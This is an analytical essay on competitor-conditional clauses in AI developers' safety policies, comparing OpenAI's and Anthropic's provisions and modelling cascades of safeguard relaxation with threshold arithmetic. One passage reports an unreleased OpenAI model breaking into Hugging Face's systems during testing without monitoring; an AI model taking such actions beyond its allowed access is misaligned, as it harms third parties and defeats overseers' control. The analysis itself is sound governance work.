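# Should an AI developer relax its safeguards when one rival does, or only when several do?

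## What is a competitor-conditional safeguard clause, and what can set it off?

A competitor-conditional clause is a provision in an AI company's safety policy that makes the company's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. In the simplest case, the company promises to protect its models to a certain standard but reserves the right to fall below it if other companies do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has kept some version of such a clause in its policy since 2023. Whoever drafts the clause has to decide whether one rival's lapse is enough to release the company from its promise or whether several rivals must lapse.

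### Frontier developers and what safeguards cost them

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the current highest level of capability. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines the term more precisely as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the bill, a frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous year.

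Safeguards are the measures that limit catastrophic harm from such a model. The Californian statute defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Developers tend to mean something larger, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. For models that could help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, the company promises classifier guards (automated filters against dangerous use), access controls, payments to outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who has the weights may be able to remove the model's training to refuse, as Holden Karnofsky explained in a 2024 primer for the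 Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

All this slows a developer down. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and its alignment (how far a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called six weeks very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He also wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue, or large parts of its commercial lead, for its mission. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also accepted that focusing more on safety would mean giving something up, and thought it worth doing, according to Deccan Chronicle's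 *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

Filters also drive away customers. Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that making a model reliably refuse harmful requests, without training it to refuse nearly all requests, was an open problem. Anthropic exempts trusted users from some of its filters, presumably to win back people such as vaccine researchers, whose harmless questions look dangerous. Some protections are so demanding that a developer may decline to promise them unilaterally. One is RAND Security Level 4, a standard meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing weights. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund found that Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of the RSP moved this standard from the company's own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

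Developers set out their safeguards in documents usually called safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar. These frameworks are typically built from what Karnofsky called if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, then mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. A competitor-conditional clause adds another condition, about other companies.

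The frameworks began as voluntary documents, and Anthropic still describes its policy as one. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and justify any material change within 30 days. But the law leaves them wide freedom over the content, and Anthropic keeps a separate document for its statutory duties. So a developer with no competitor-conditional clause can still weaken its voluntary promises by amending them. A clause adds advance notice, because rivals can read which conduct will release the developer from its promises and act on that, for better or worse.

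### Why a developer would look at its rivals

Anthropic has published the fullest case for conditional promises. It argues that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on many developers. If one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence events. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

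In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework able to slow AI development, acknowledging that competitive pressure keeps any single company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* likened the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would do better by cooperating but each has a reason not to. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that restraint among American companies would probably not be enough, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

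This reasoning contains two claims, which support different triggers. The first is that a safeguard achieves little once others have dropped theirs. This is roughly right for misuse filters, because a would-be poisoner refused by one model can turn to an equally capable model that will help, so one rival's public lapse may destroy much of the filter's value. The claim is much weaker for alignment and internal controls, because a model that sabotages its own developer's research is a hazard whatever rivals do.

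The other claim is that a developer that maintains its safeguards falls behind companies that have shed the expense, and so loses influence. How far it falls behind depends on how many rivals have relaxed their safeguards and how strong those rivals are. One small company doing so might make little difference. This claim therefore gives less support to a clause that lets a developer relax its safeguards as soon as one rival does, unless that rival is large.

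There are also reasons to be wary of tying safeguards to rivals at all. Amodei maintains that good practice spreads by example. Recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and those companies then take more interest in it. If he is right, a developer that relaxes its safeguards loses some of its influence over the others just when their safeguards are weakening. Williams and Freund warn that a developer with an escape clause has an incentive to argue that relaxing would add little to existing risk, even when it would add a lot. Both points favour a trigger that a developer cannot easily invoke on a pretext.

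### Trigger, confirmation, response

A competitor-conditional safeguard clause might read, "If two rivals release models that can help a novice build a biological weapon, without misuse filters comparable to ours, and an outside auditor confirms this, we may postpone our next security upgrade by up to 90 days." The clause specifies what rivals must do, who must confirm it, and how far the developer may then relax its safeguards.

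- The trigger is the state of the world that releases the holder: two rivals, dangerous models, no comparable filters.
- The confirmation is the way anyone establishes that this state has come about. Here an auditor decides. In other designs the holder judges for itself, on whatever standard of evidence it has set.
- The response is what the holder may then do. Here it may delay one upgrade for 90 days, while its existing filters stay where they are.

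Karnofsky divided if-then commitments in much the same way, into a tripwire capability, the tests that show whether a model is near it, and the mitigations that follow. Separating these parts matters more when the condition concerns other companies, because a developer can test its own model but mostly cannot test a rival's security. Anthropic concedes that it will often not know enough to tell whether one of its competitor scenarios applies, and will have to use its best judgement.

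Even a company's publicly announced actions can be hard for outsiders to interpret. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quoted Amodei's announcement. One commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later training stages anyway. Nobody in the discussion could settle the question. If observers cannot be sure that a developer is holding back, they will often be unsure whether it has stopped holding back.

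The three parts can partly substitute for one another. A strict standard of proof slows down even an easily triggered clause, and a lax one lets a developer act on rumours of several lapses when only one has occurred. A mild response makes it less dangerous to relax safeguards early. To compare triggers fairly, we have to hold confirmation and response fixed. From here on, we focus on the trigger and assume that everyone can see who has lapsed, except where evidence is itself at issue.

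### Three kinds of trigger

A developer lapses when it abandons its safeguards or releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Three kinds of trigger depend on lapses in different ways.

A single-lapse trigger fires as soon as one rival lapses. A multi-rival trigger fires only when a stated number of rivals, two or more, have lapsed. A compute-share trigger fires when the companies that have lapsed, however many there are, together hold a stated share of frontier compute (the computing power available to frontier developers for training and running their models).

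Suppose there are *n* frontier developers, including the holder of the clause, so the holder has *n* − 1 rivals. Let *k* be the number of rivals that have lapsed.

- Single-lapse trigger: relax when *k* ≥ 1.
- Multi-rival trigger: relax when *k* ≥ *r*, for some stated *r* of at least 2.
- Compute-share trigger: relax when the shares *s* of the lapsed rivals add up to at least θ, where the shares of all *n* developers sum to 1.

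With θ at 30%, a rival that owns 35% of frontier compute can set off the compute-share trigger alone, while three rivals with 8% each cannot, because their combined share is only 24%. One lapse can therefore be enough if the rival is large, but small rivals can set off the trigger only if several of them lapse.

### "Hold while *m* keep" and "relax when some lapse"

Drafters can also write a clause that counts the developers still keeping their safeguards, such as "we will hold while at least *m* of the *n* developers keep their safeguards." This releases the holder under the same conditions as a clause triggered when at least *n* − *m* + 1 developers relax theirs, though it sounds more cooperative.

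The holder counts as a keeper until it relaxes its own safeguards, so if *k* rivals have lapsed, *n* − *k* developers still keep theirs. The holder is bound as long as *n* − *k* is at least *m*. It is first released when only *m* − 1 keepers remain, which happens when *k* reaches *n* − *m* + 1. So "hold while at least *m* of *n* keep" and "relax when *n* − *m* + 1 rivals have lapsed" describe the same trigger.

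When *m* equals *n*, the promise becomes "we will hold as long as everyone holds", and the number of lapses needed to set off the clause is *n* − *n* + 1, which is 1. The promise is therefore a single-lapse trigger, even though it sounds generous.

A realistic value for *n* is 6, which gives the holder five rivals. Six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight in September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

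| The holder keeps its safeguards while at least | It may relax once | Keepers at that moment, the holder included |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 keep theirs | 1 rival has lapsed | 5 |
| 5 of 6 keep theirs | 2 rivals have lapsed | 4 |
| 3 of 6 keep theirs | 4 rivals have lapsed | 2 |

At *m* = 1 the formula calls for six lapses among five rivals, which cannot happen, so the promise is unconditional.

It is easy to miscount by one when wording the threshold. "At least five of the six of us" allows one lapse, but "at least five other companies" allows none in the same industry, because there are only five others.

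The equivalence also assumes that everyone knows the facts. When they don't, the burden of proof matters. A developer that will relax its safeguards on proof that a rival has lapsed must keep them while there is doubt, but one that will keep them only on proof that every rival is doing the same is free to relax while there is doubt, and may never be bound even if no rival has lapsed. One of the competitor commitments in Anthropic's present policy has this second form, although the company promises certain basic protections whatever its rivals do. Williams and Freund describe the change from the older policy similarly. They say Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection and reserve the right to lower it, and now starts at a lower level and raises it if others do or if it has a clear lead.

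### The trade-off

If a clause requires only a few rivals to lapse, one company can undo everyone's restraint. Suppose all six developers have clauses that a single rival's lapse can trigger. When the most reckless of them relaxes its safeguards, it frees the other five to relax theirs the same day. Clauses that require somewhat more lapses can still be triggered one after another if each relaxation counts as a lapse under the next company's clause.

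The more rivals that must lapse before a developer may relax its safeguards, the longer it is exposed. Suppose one rival lapses in January, another in April, and two more in October. A developer with *m* = 6 may relax in January, one with *m* = 5 in April, and one with *m* = 3 only in October, after nine months of maintaining safeguards that a growing number of its competitors have dropped. Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so even the wait from January to April could use up a whole lead if dropping its safeguards saved the January defector that much time. If no second rival ever lapses, the developer with *m* = 5 is never released, and the lone defector keeps whatever it gained.

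## What do the published clauses count today?

Under both OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies, a single rival can change what the company must do. OpenAI commits to keeping its safeguards, with an exception if another developer goes without them. Anthropic accepts certain duties to delay only while every relevant competitor is either well behind or demonstrably careful.

### OpenAI's exception for "another" developer

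OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (AI that speeds up AI research). It concerns severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each area has two levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases existing risks, for example by giving a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. A Critical model creates a new kind of risk, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended computer systems without human help. OpenAI promises to have sufficient safeguards in place before it deploys a High model and while it is still developing a Critical one.

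The competitor-conditional clause is section 4.3, "Marginal risk". Marginal risk is the danger that one company's model adds to the danger that other models already pose. OpenAI considers the possibility that "another frontier AI model developer" will develop or release a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It could then adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in the same area, on four conditions:

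- OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that the other developer has done this.
- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

"Another" is singular, and OpenAI sets no minimum for the other developer's size, customers or computing power, so a lapse by any one rival could trigger the clause. The clause permits OpenAI to relax its safeguards but does not require it to. The framework uses the verb "could", and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement that accompanied it, uses "may". More importantly, the announcement mentions only a rival that releases a high-risk system, while the framework also covers one that merely develops it. Outsiders can test a released model's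 filters, but they can seldom find out how well a company protects a model that it keeps to itself, so the condition of rigorous confirmation would be much harder to meet for an unreleased model.

The requirement to stay more protective than the other developer is weak when that rival has no misuse filter, because almost any filter would meet it. Most of the restraint then has to come from the condition about overall risk, which can make the clause depend somewhat on the rival's size. If a small company released an unfiltered model that few people had heard of and OpenAI then dropped its own filters, many more people would have access to the same dangerous help, and the condition would fail. If the unfiltered model is famous, free and as capable as OpenAI's, OpenAI has a better argument that its filters no longer prevent much. But OpenAI makes this assessment itself, and it has given no figure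 for how much extra risk would be meaningful.

The same condition should protect some safeguards almost completely. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do and so had not been monitoring it. OpenAI has since required continuous monitoring for its most capable training runs, which takes about 20% more computing. A rival that skipped such monitoring would avoid the extra computing, but another break-out from OpenAI would be just as harmful, so OpenAI could hardly cite the rival's choice as a reason to switch its own monitoring off.

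Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions under section 4.2 of the framework, where an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards for a planned release are sufficient. The group considers, among other evidence, the baseline risk from other companies' dangerous models and any public evidence of how those companies protect those models. OpenAI doesn't specify a number of rivals for this review or repeat the four conditions there. On a plain reading, the group could find weaker safeguards sufficient because similar models are already on the market, and OpenAI would never have to announce an adjustment under section 4.3. OpenAI does promise to publish any context that was decisive for a major release, subject to redaction.

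### The statutory document and the coming rewrite

OpenAI has since published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its published framework under Californian law and as the public summary of its framework under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its sections on assessing, accepting and mitigating risk contain no counterpart to the rival clause. If a model's remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI promises not to deploy it without further mitigations, and makes no exception for what competitors have released. When it announced the document in May, OpenAI (2026) called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

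The voluntary policy still contains the clause, but the central provisions of the statutory one do not. In California, a relaxation under section 4.3 would therefore still have to fit within the *Frontier Governance Framework*, unless OpenAI amended that document too. This may not be much of an obstacle, because words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable" leave OpenAI a good deal of discretion.

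Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its voluntary policy. According to Constantin, the company's reason was that the document, which mostly dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, it still applied the existing framework to its Astra model, the first it placed at the Critical level, for cybersecurity.

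That designation makes section 4.3 more consequential, though its wording has not changed. When OpenAI wrote the section, it had no Critical models, and its policy was to halt development if one appeared, until it had specified adequate safeguards. The section covers both High and Critical systems, so OpenAI could now cite a rival's unprotected Critical model as grounds for lowering its own strictest safeguards.

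### Anthropic's commitments related to competitors

Anthropic's policy originally made firmer promises. Williams and Freund recount that in the first version, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In May 2025 Anthropic still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The company now says it made that older promise regardless of whether other developers did the same. This slightly overstates the promise, because Anthropic had reserved a right to lower its protections.

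Version 3.0 (February 2026) has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Anthropic has kept the appendix through version 3.4, which has been in force since 8 July 2026. It describes three scenarios and makes a commitment for each.

- **Anthropic in the lead.** Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends once it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
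- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors who have a highly capable model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained. It will then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can.
- **General upleveling.** Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has introduced a significantly better mitigation, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

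To see how the two duties to delay fit together, suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and knows everything relevant about its competitors.

| Competitors that have such a model or soon will | Of these, competitors with strong safety arguments | What the appendix requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Delay until Anthropic can show that catastrophic risk is contained |
| 3 | 3 | Delay until Anthropic matches the three |
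| 3 | 2 | No delay |
| 1 | 0 | No delay |

One careless competitor at the frontier is enough to remove both of Anthropic's duties to delay, and a second makes no further difference. Anthropic no longer has to delay as the leader, because a competitor has caught up, and it does not have to delay to match its competitors, because not all of them are safe.

Strictly speaking, the leader's duty ends when a competitor catches up, even one with excellent safeguards. The matching duty then applies to Anthropic only if all the other competitors at the frontier are equally careful. If even one is not, Anthropic has neither duty.

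The standards of proof make it even easier for Anthropic to be released from its commitments. Anthropic needs clear evidence before it must act as a leader, but it can stop as soon as it no longer believes its lead is significant. Its duty to match competitors' safeguards also requires proof, so a competitor that publishes nothing about its safeguards could keep that duty from ever arising.

The commitment on upleveling follows the best competitor instead of the worst. If four of five competitors were reckless but the fifth had found a cheap and much better way to detect attempts to get around a model's filters, Anthropic would still have to make a significant effort to match the fifth. However, this is the only one of the three commitments without a firm duty to delay.

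### Whether the duties to delay have begun

Both duties to delay concern highly capable models, which Anthropic defines by a threshold for automated AI research. Its models reach the threshold if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. They also reach it if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation and seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

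Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that Anthropic declared in a securities filing of 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models. The day before, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, while admitting uncertainty. The evaluation organisation METR had access to Anthropic's private data, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated from Anthropic's own figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations nonetheless leaned towards thinking that the models had not yet crossed the threshold.

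The leader's scenario includes models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so an expectation about future models may be enough to satisfy its first half. The second half requires clear evidence that nobody will soon follow, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The matching duty would require strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have contained catastrophic risk. OpenAI's admission about the unmonitored model makes that difficult to claim for the summer of 2026, whatever its new monitoring has achieved since. On the most natural reading, then, the appendix requires no delay at present. Anthropic has not publicly settled the matter. Zinner notes that the company is still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, and that its redactions kept METR from sharing the forecasts outsiders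 would need to form their own view.

### What Anthropic may still do, and what it must explain

Anthropic can keep its safeguards even when the appendix does not require them. In the preamble, it reserves the option of refusing to train or deploy a model in cases the appendix does not cover, and writes that it would strongly consider pausing in such cases to make its models safer. In April, Anthropic (2026) explained that readers had found the first wording unclear on this point, and that the company had always been free to pause. The training delay it announced in November is one such pause, since Amodei presented the company's recent measures as voluntary and unilateral.

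Anthropic's unconditional protections also stay in place, and it plans to extend them at the automated-research threshold. It would then log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or the models. A competitor's carelessness removes only the further obligation to hold back a model until Anthropic can make a strong case that it is safe.

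Rivals can also matter under the policy's rules for risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their dangers. Anthropic may conclude that AI systems such as its own impose a high level of risk across the industry, yet defend going ahead partly on the ground that its own models add little. It must then compare its models and safeguards with those of relevant competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, describe the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in choosing the board, as well as from the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

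Anthropic's rules do not specify how many rivals must relax their safeguards before Anthropic can relax its own. They differ from OpenAI's clause mainly in how they restrain the developer. OpenAI must remain more protective than the rival it is responding to, but its ordinary leadership can make the decision. Anthropic needs higher-level approval and a fuller explanation, but has set no minimum for its safeguards relative to anyone else's.

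### Statements outside the policies

Companies also make conditional promises in less formal places. In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, stated that the company expects to slow down if others at or near the frontier verifiably do. How many rivals must slow down first depends on what "others" means. If it means all of them, one holdout is enough to keep Anthropic at full speed, as under the matching duty. If it means most of them, or those that matter most, Anthropic could slow down despite a lone holdout, which would be closer to a multi-rival design. The statement only describes what the company expects, so it doesn't commit Anthropic to either reading.

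Amodei has also made a promise that would hold however many rivals relaxed their safeguards. He calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build the technology first, its benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he adds, "we would stop". But this promise depends on the company's own beliefs, and Amodei names no test that would show outsiders when those had changed.

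### No number above one

The provisions in the two companies' policies can now be classified by the number of rivals it takes to set them off.

| Provision | Rivals needed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, marginal risk (section 4.3) | One that develops or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its safeguards in that area |
| OpenAI, baseline risk (section 4.2) | No number | The Safety Advisory Group weighs other companies' deployments |
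| Anthropic, in the lead | One that catches up | The duty to delay ends |
| Anthropic, matching competitors | One at the frontier without a strong safety argument | The duty to delay does not apply |
| Anthropic, upleveling | One that improves | Anthropic must try to match it |
| Anthropic, marginal risk in risk reports | No number | Anthropic owes a fuller explanation and may need higher approval |

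None of these provisions requires two lapses, and none refers to a share of frontier compute. OpenAI and Anthropic quantify competitors only with the words "another", "a" and "all", though both use numbers elsewhere. OpenAI counts self-improvement as Critical if, among other possibilities, a model produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Anthropic illustrates its threshold with an example in which a year's progress rises from a ninefold to an eighty-one-fold gain.

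OpenAI and Anthropic could raise their thresholds by changing a few words. OpenAI could write "two other frontier AI model developers" in section 4.3. Anthropic could replace "all competitors" with "all competitors but one" in its matching scenario, and would then have to delay until a second competitor at the frontier fell short. The leader's duty is harder to convert, because a single competitor that catches up ends the lead.

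In its recommendations for the whole industry, by contrast, Anthropic proposes that developers calibrate the security of their most dangerous models to the strongest plausible attacker not bound by a credible safety regime. Companies inside the regime would not have to treat one another as likely thieves of model weights, but one powerful outsider would be a reason for all of them to strengthen their security. Whether a defection should raise or lower a safeguard depends on what the safeguard is for, and a clause that refers to safeguards in general obscures this difference.

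### The companies' reasons and their critics

OpenAI says it included its clause because a rival's unprotected system could raise the baseline risk and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. This reasoning fits a threshold of one rival fairly well, at least for misuse filters and when the rival's model is widely available. To avoid a race to the bottom, OpenAI added a requirement that it remain more protective than the rival.

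A threshold of one rival fits Anthropic's worry about losing ground to careless developers less well, unless that rival is strong. The best defence of the threshold is that only competitors that have a highly capable model, or will soon have one, count under the matching duty, and a company that can build such a model is strong enough to set the pace by itself. This is plausible for a rival that is level with Anthropic or ahead of it, but less so for one that has few chips and few customers and will have such a model only "soon".

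Anthropic also hopes its commitments will reward competitors who invest in showing that they are safe. The word "all" works against this, because if one frontier company will never make a strong safety argument, the others cannot bind Anthropic to the matching duty however much they disclose. If the clause said "all but one", their disclosures could still bind it.

Some critics doubt that the policies bind the companies much. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the 2025 version was better structured than its predecessor and took more account of misaligned models used inside the company. But OpenAI had not specified how confident it must be that its safeguards work, so in his view the document "isn't much of a commitment". If that is right, OpenAI will seldom need section 4.3, because a company that can call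 a modest safeguard sufficient has no reason to announce that a rival's conduct has released it from a stronger one. OpenAI does have to set a measure and a threshold of effectiveness for each safeguard it selects, which partly answers the objection, but it chooses the threshold itself.

OpenAI has also used its freedom to amend the policy. Its 2025 revision stopped tracking persuasion as a danger, arguing that the problem calls for society-wide solutions and does not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument entirely unpersuasive. He accepted that society must respond to many aspects of persuasion, but denied that this excused OpenAI. His objection concerns which dangers OpenAI tracks, not the rival clause, but it bears on how many lapses that clause should require. If OpenAI required five lapses before it could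 relax under section 4.3, it could still rewrite the section after one. A higher number would make the rewrite more embarrassing but would do little else to prevent it.

Another objection is to measuring safety against competitors at all. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in October that a company can be the best of the available alternatives and still be inadequate to the situation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses Anthropic as a whole, but the point applies directly to a promise to match competitors or to stay above the worst of them. A company can keep such a promise in full while every company is unsafe. Anthropic has anticipated part of this. It undertakes to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risks from everyone else's, but learning of a high risk from a risk report does not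 make readers any safer.

More broadly, Anthropic thinks third parties should decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Amodei therefore wants democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together. Mowshowitz is sceptical of the company's efforts here too. He thought a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

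The current rules most directly address Williams and Freund's worry that a company will understate the risk its own relaxation adds. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge an adjustment, and Anthropic needs approval from its board and trust when it relies heavily on a marginal-risk argument. If Anthropic redacts important information from the public risk report on a highly capable model, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly unredacted version. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and publishes an opinion on its reasoning. But the reviewer has no veto, and Anthropic asks the reviewer to give the opinion within 30 days of receiving the report, by which time Anthropic may already have acted.

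## How can one lapse undo everyone's safeguards, and how much does a higher number help?

Whether one rival's lapse stays isolated or starts a chain of others depends on the wording of every other developer's clause. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) presents a simple sociological model of such chains. It covers choices between two actions, such as joining a riot or staying out of it, where the appeal of joining depends on how many others have already joined.

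### A crowd of 100

Granovetter gives each person a threshold, which is the number of others who must have joined before that person will. Suppose 100 people are in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window alone. The person with threshold 1 then joins, those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the window would still break, but nobody would join a lone rioter, so the riot would end with one person.

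The two crowds differ only in one person's threshold, and only by one. Granovetter supposes that newspapers would describe the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them. For the same reason, the average threshold is a poor guide to how many people will riot. In another example, the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25. At most about six people riot when the standard deviation is below about 12.2, but nearly everyone does when it is just above that value.

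To find where a chain stops, let F(x) be the number of people whose thresholds are x or lower. If x people are rioting now, F(x) people will be rioting a moment later, so the riot stops growing at the first x for which F(x) = x. According to *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020), the condition for a complete cascade is that F(x) is greater than x for every x from zero to one less than the size of the group.

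### Six developers

Suppose there are six AI developers, and each has a threshold, which is the number of others that must lapse before it follows. A developer with a threshold of 0 will lapse whatever the others do. A threshold of 1 is a single-lapse trigger, and 2 or more is a multi-rival trigger. A developer that will never follow can be given a threshold of 6, because it has only five rivals. Assume for now that everyone sees every lapse, that each developer relaxes its safeguards as soon as its threshold is met, and that the others count this as a lapse.

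| The six developers' numbers | Total lapsed after each round | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, then 6 | All lapse |
| 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1, then 5, then 6 | All lapse |
| 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1, then 2, then 6 | All lapse |
| 0, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1, then 2 | Four keep their safeguards |

In the second row, one developer has a more cautious clause than its rivals. This only delays its lapse by one round, because the four rivals with single-lapse triggers produce far more lapses than it requires. In the third row, four of the six developers have multi-rival triggers, but they still relax their safeguards because the one developer with a single-lapse trigger turns the first lapse into two. If that developer had also required two lapses, the chain would have stopped at the first developer. In the last row, exactly two developers have numbers of 2 or lower, so the chain stops at two.

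Greater caution on average does not by itself prevent a collapse either. The numbers 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 have a higher average than those in the last row, but they still produce a complete collapse, as in Granovetter's first crowd.

For a chain to stop at x lapses, all the remaining developers must have numbers above x. With six developers, stopping it at one lapse takes five that require at least two lapses, and stopping it at two takes four that require at least three. Two developers with high numbers can also keep each other from lapsing. If the numbers are 0, 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5, four developers lapse, but the last two don't, because each would lapse only after the other did. A developer can be sure of holding out alone only if its promise is unconditional.

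Real chains may be weaker than this, since OpenAI, for one, must stay more protective than the rival it is responding to. A third developer might find OpenAI's reduced safeguards still comparable to its own and so have no grounds to relax. Drafters could break the chain deliberately by counting only lapses that began independently, not those that another company's clause allows. However, a company that simply wanted to drop its safeguards might present the change as a permitted response.

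Lapses can also spread between companies whose policies have no clause allowing them to relax safeguards when rivals do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a review of AI governance, cites METR for the point that when one laboratory weakens its safety standards, the others face market incentives to follow. A company under that pressure can amend its policy, so it may relax its safeguards after fewer rivals have done so than its published number requires.

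### The chance that a trigger is met

Suppose each of five rivals has a 10% chance of lapsing in a given year, independently of the others. The 10% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the true rate. The chance that none lapses is 0.9^5, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one does and a single-lapse trigger is met. The chance of exactly one lapse is 5 × 0.1 × 0.9^4, or 33%, which leaves an 8.1% chance of two or more. The chance of exactly two is 10 × 0.1^2 × 0.9^3, or 7.3%, which leaves a 0.9% chance of three or more.

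A higher number therefore seems to help a great deal. Requiring a second lapse makes release five times less likely, and requiring a third makes it nearly ten times less likely again. But these figures hold only if the rivals do not react to one another. If they do, most of the benefit of a higher number depends on rivals adopting it too. If all five rivals have single-lapse triggers, one lapse sets off the other four, so a holder that requires three lapses has a 41% chance of release, the same as if it required one. If all six developers use the same number and each has a 10% chance of lapsing unprompted, the chance that all six lapse within the year is 47% when the number is 1, 11% when it is 2 and 1.6% when it is 3.

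Lapses also accumulate unless companies restore their safeguards. Over three years, each rival's chance of having lapsed rises to 27%, and the chance that at least two have lapsed rises to 41%. A two-lapse trigger is therefore as likely to be met within three years as a single-lapse trigger is within one.

### False reports and unclear lapses

The same calculation applies to false reports. Suppose all five rivals are keeping their safeguards, but each year a developer has a 10% chance of believing a false report that a given rival has lapsed. If one lapse is enough for the developer to relax its own safeguards, it has a 41% chance each year of doing so by mistake. Requiring two lapses cuts that to 8.1%, and requiring three cuts it to 0.9%. A two-lapse trigger protects less once one rival has really lapsed, because a false report about any of the other four is then enough, and the chance of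 that is 34%. A developer that relaxes because of a false report also creates a real lapse, which its rivals will then observe correctly.

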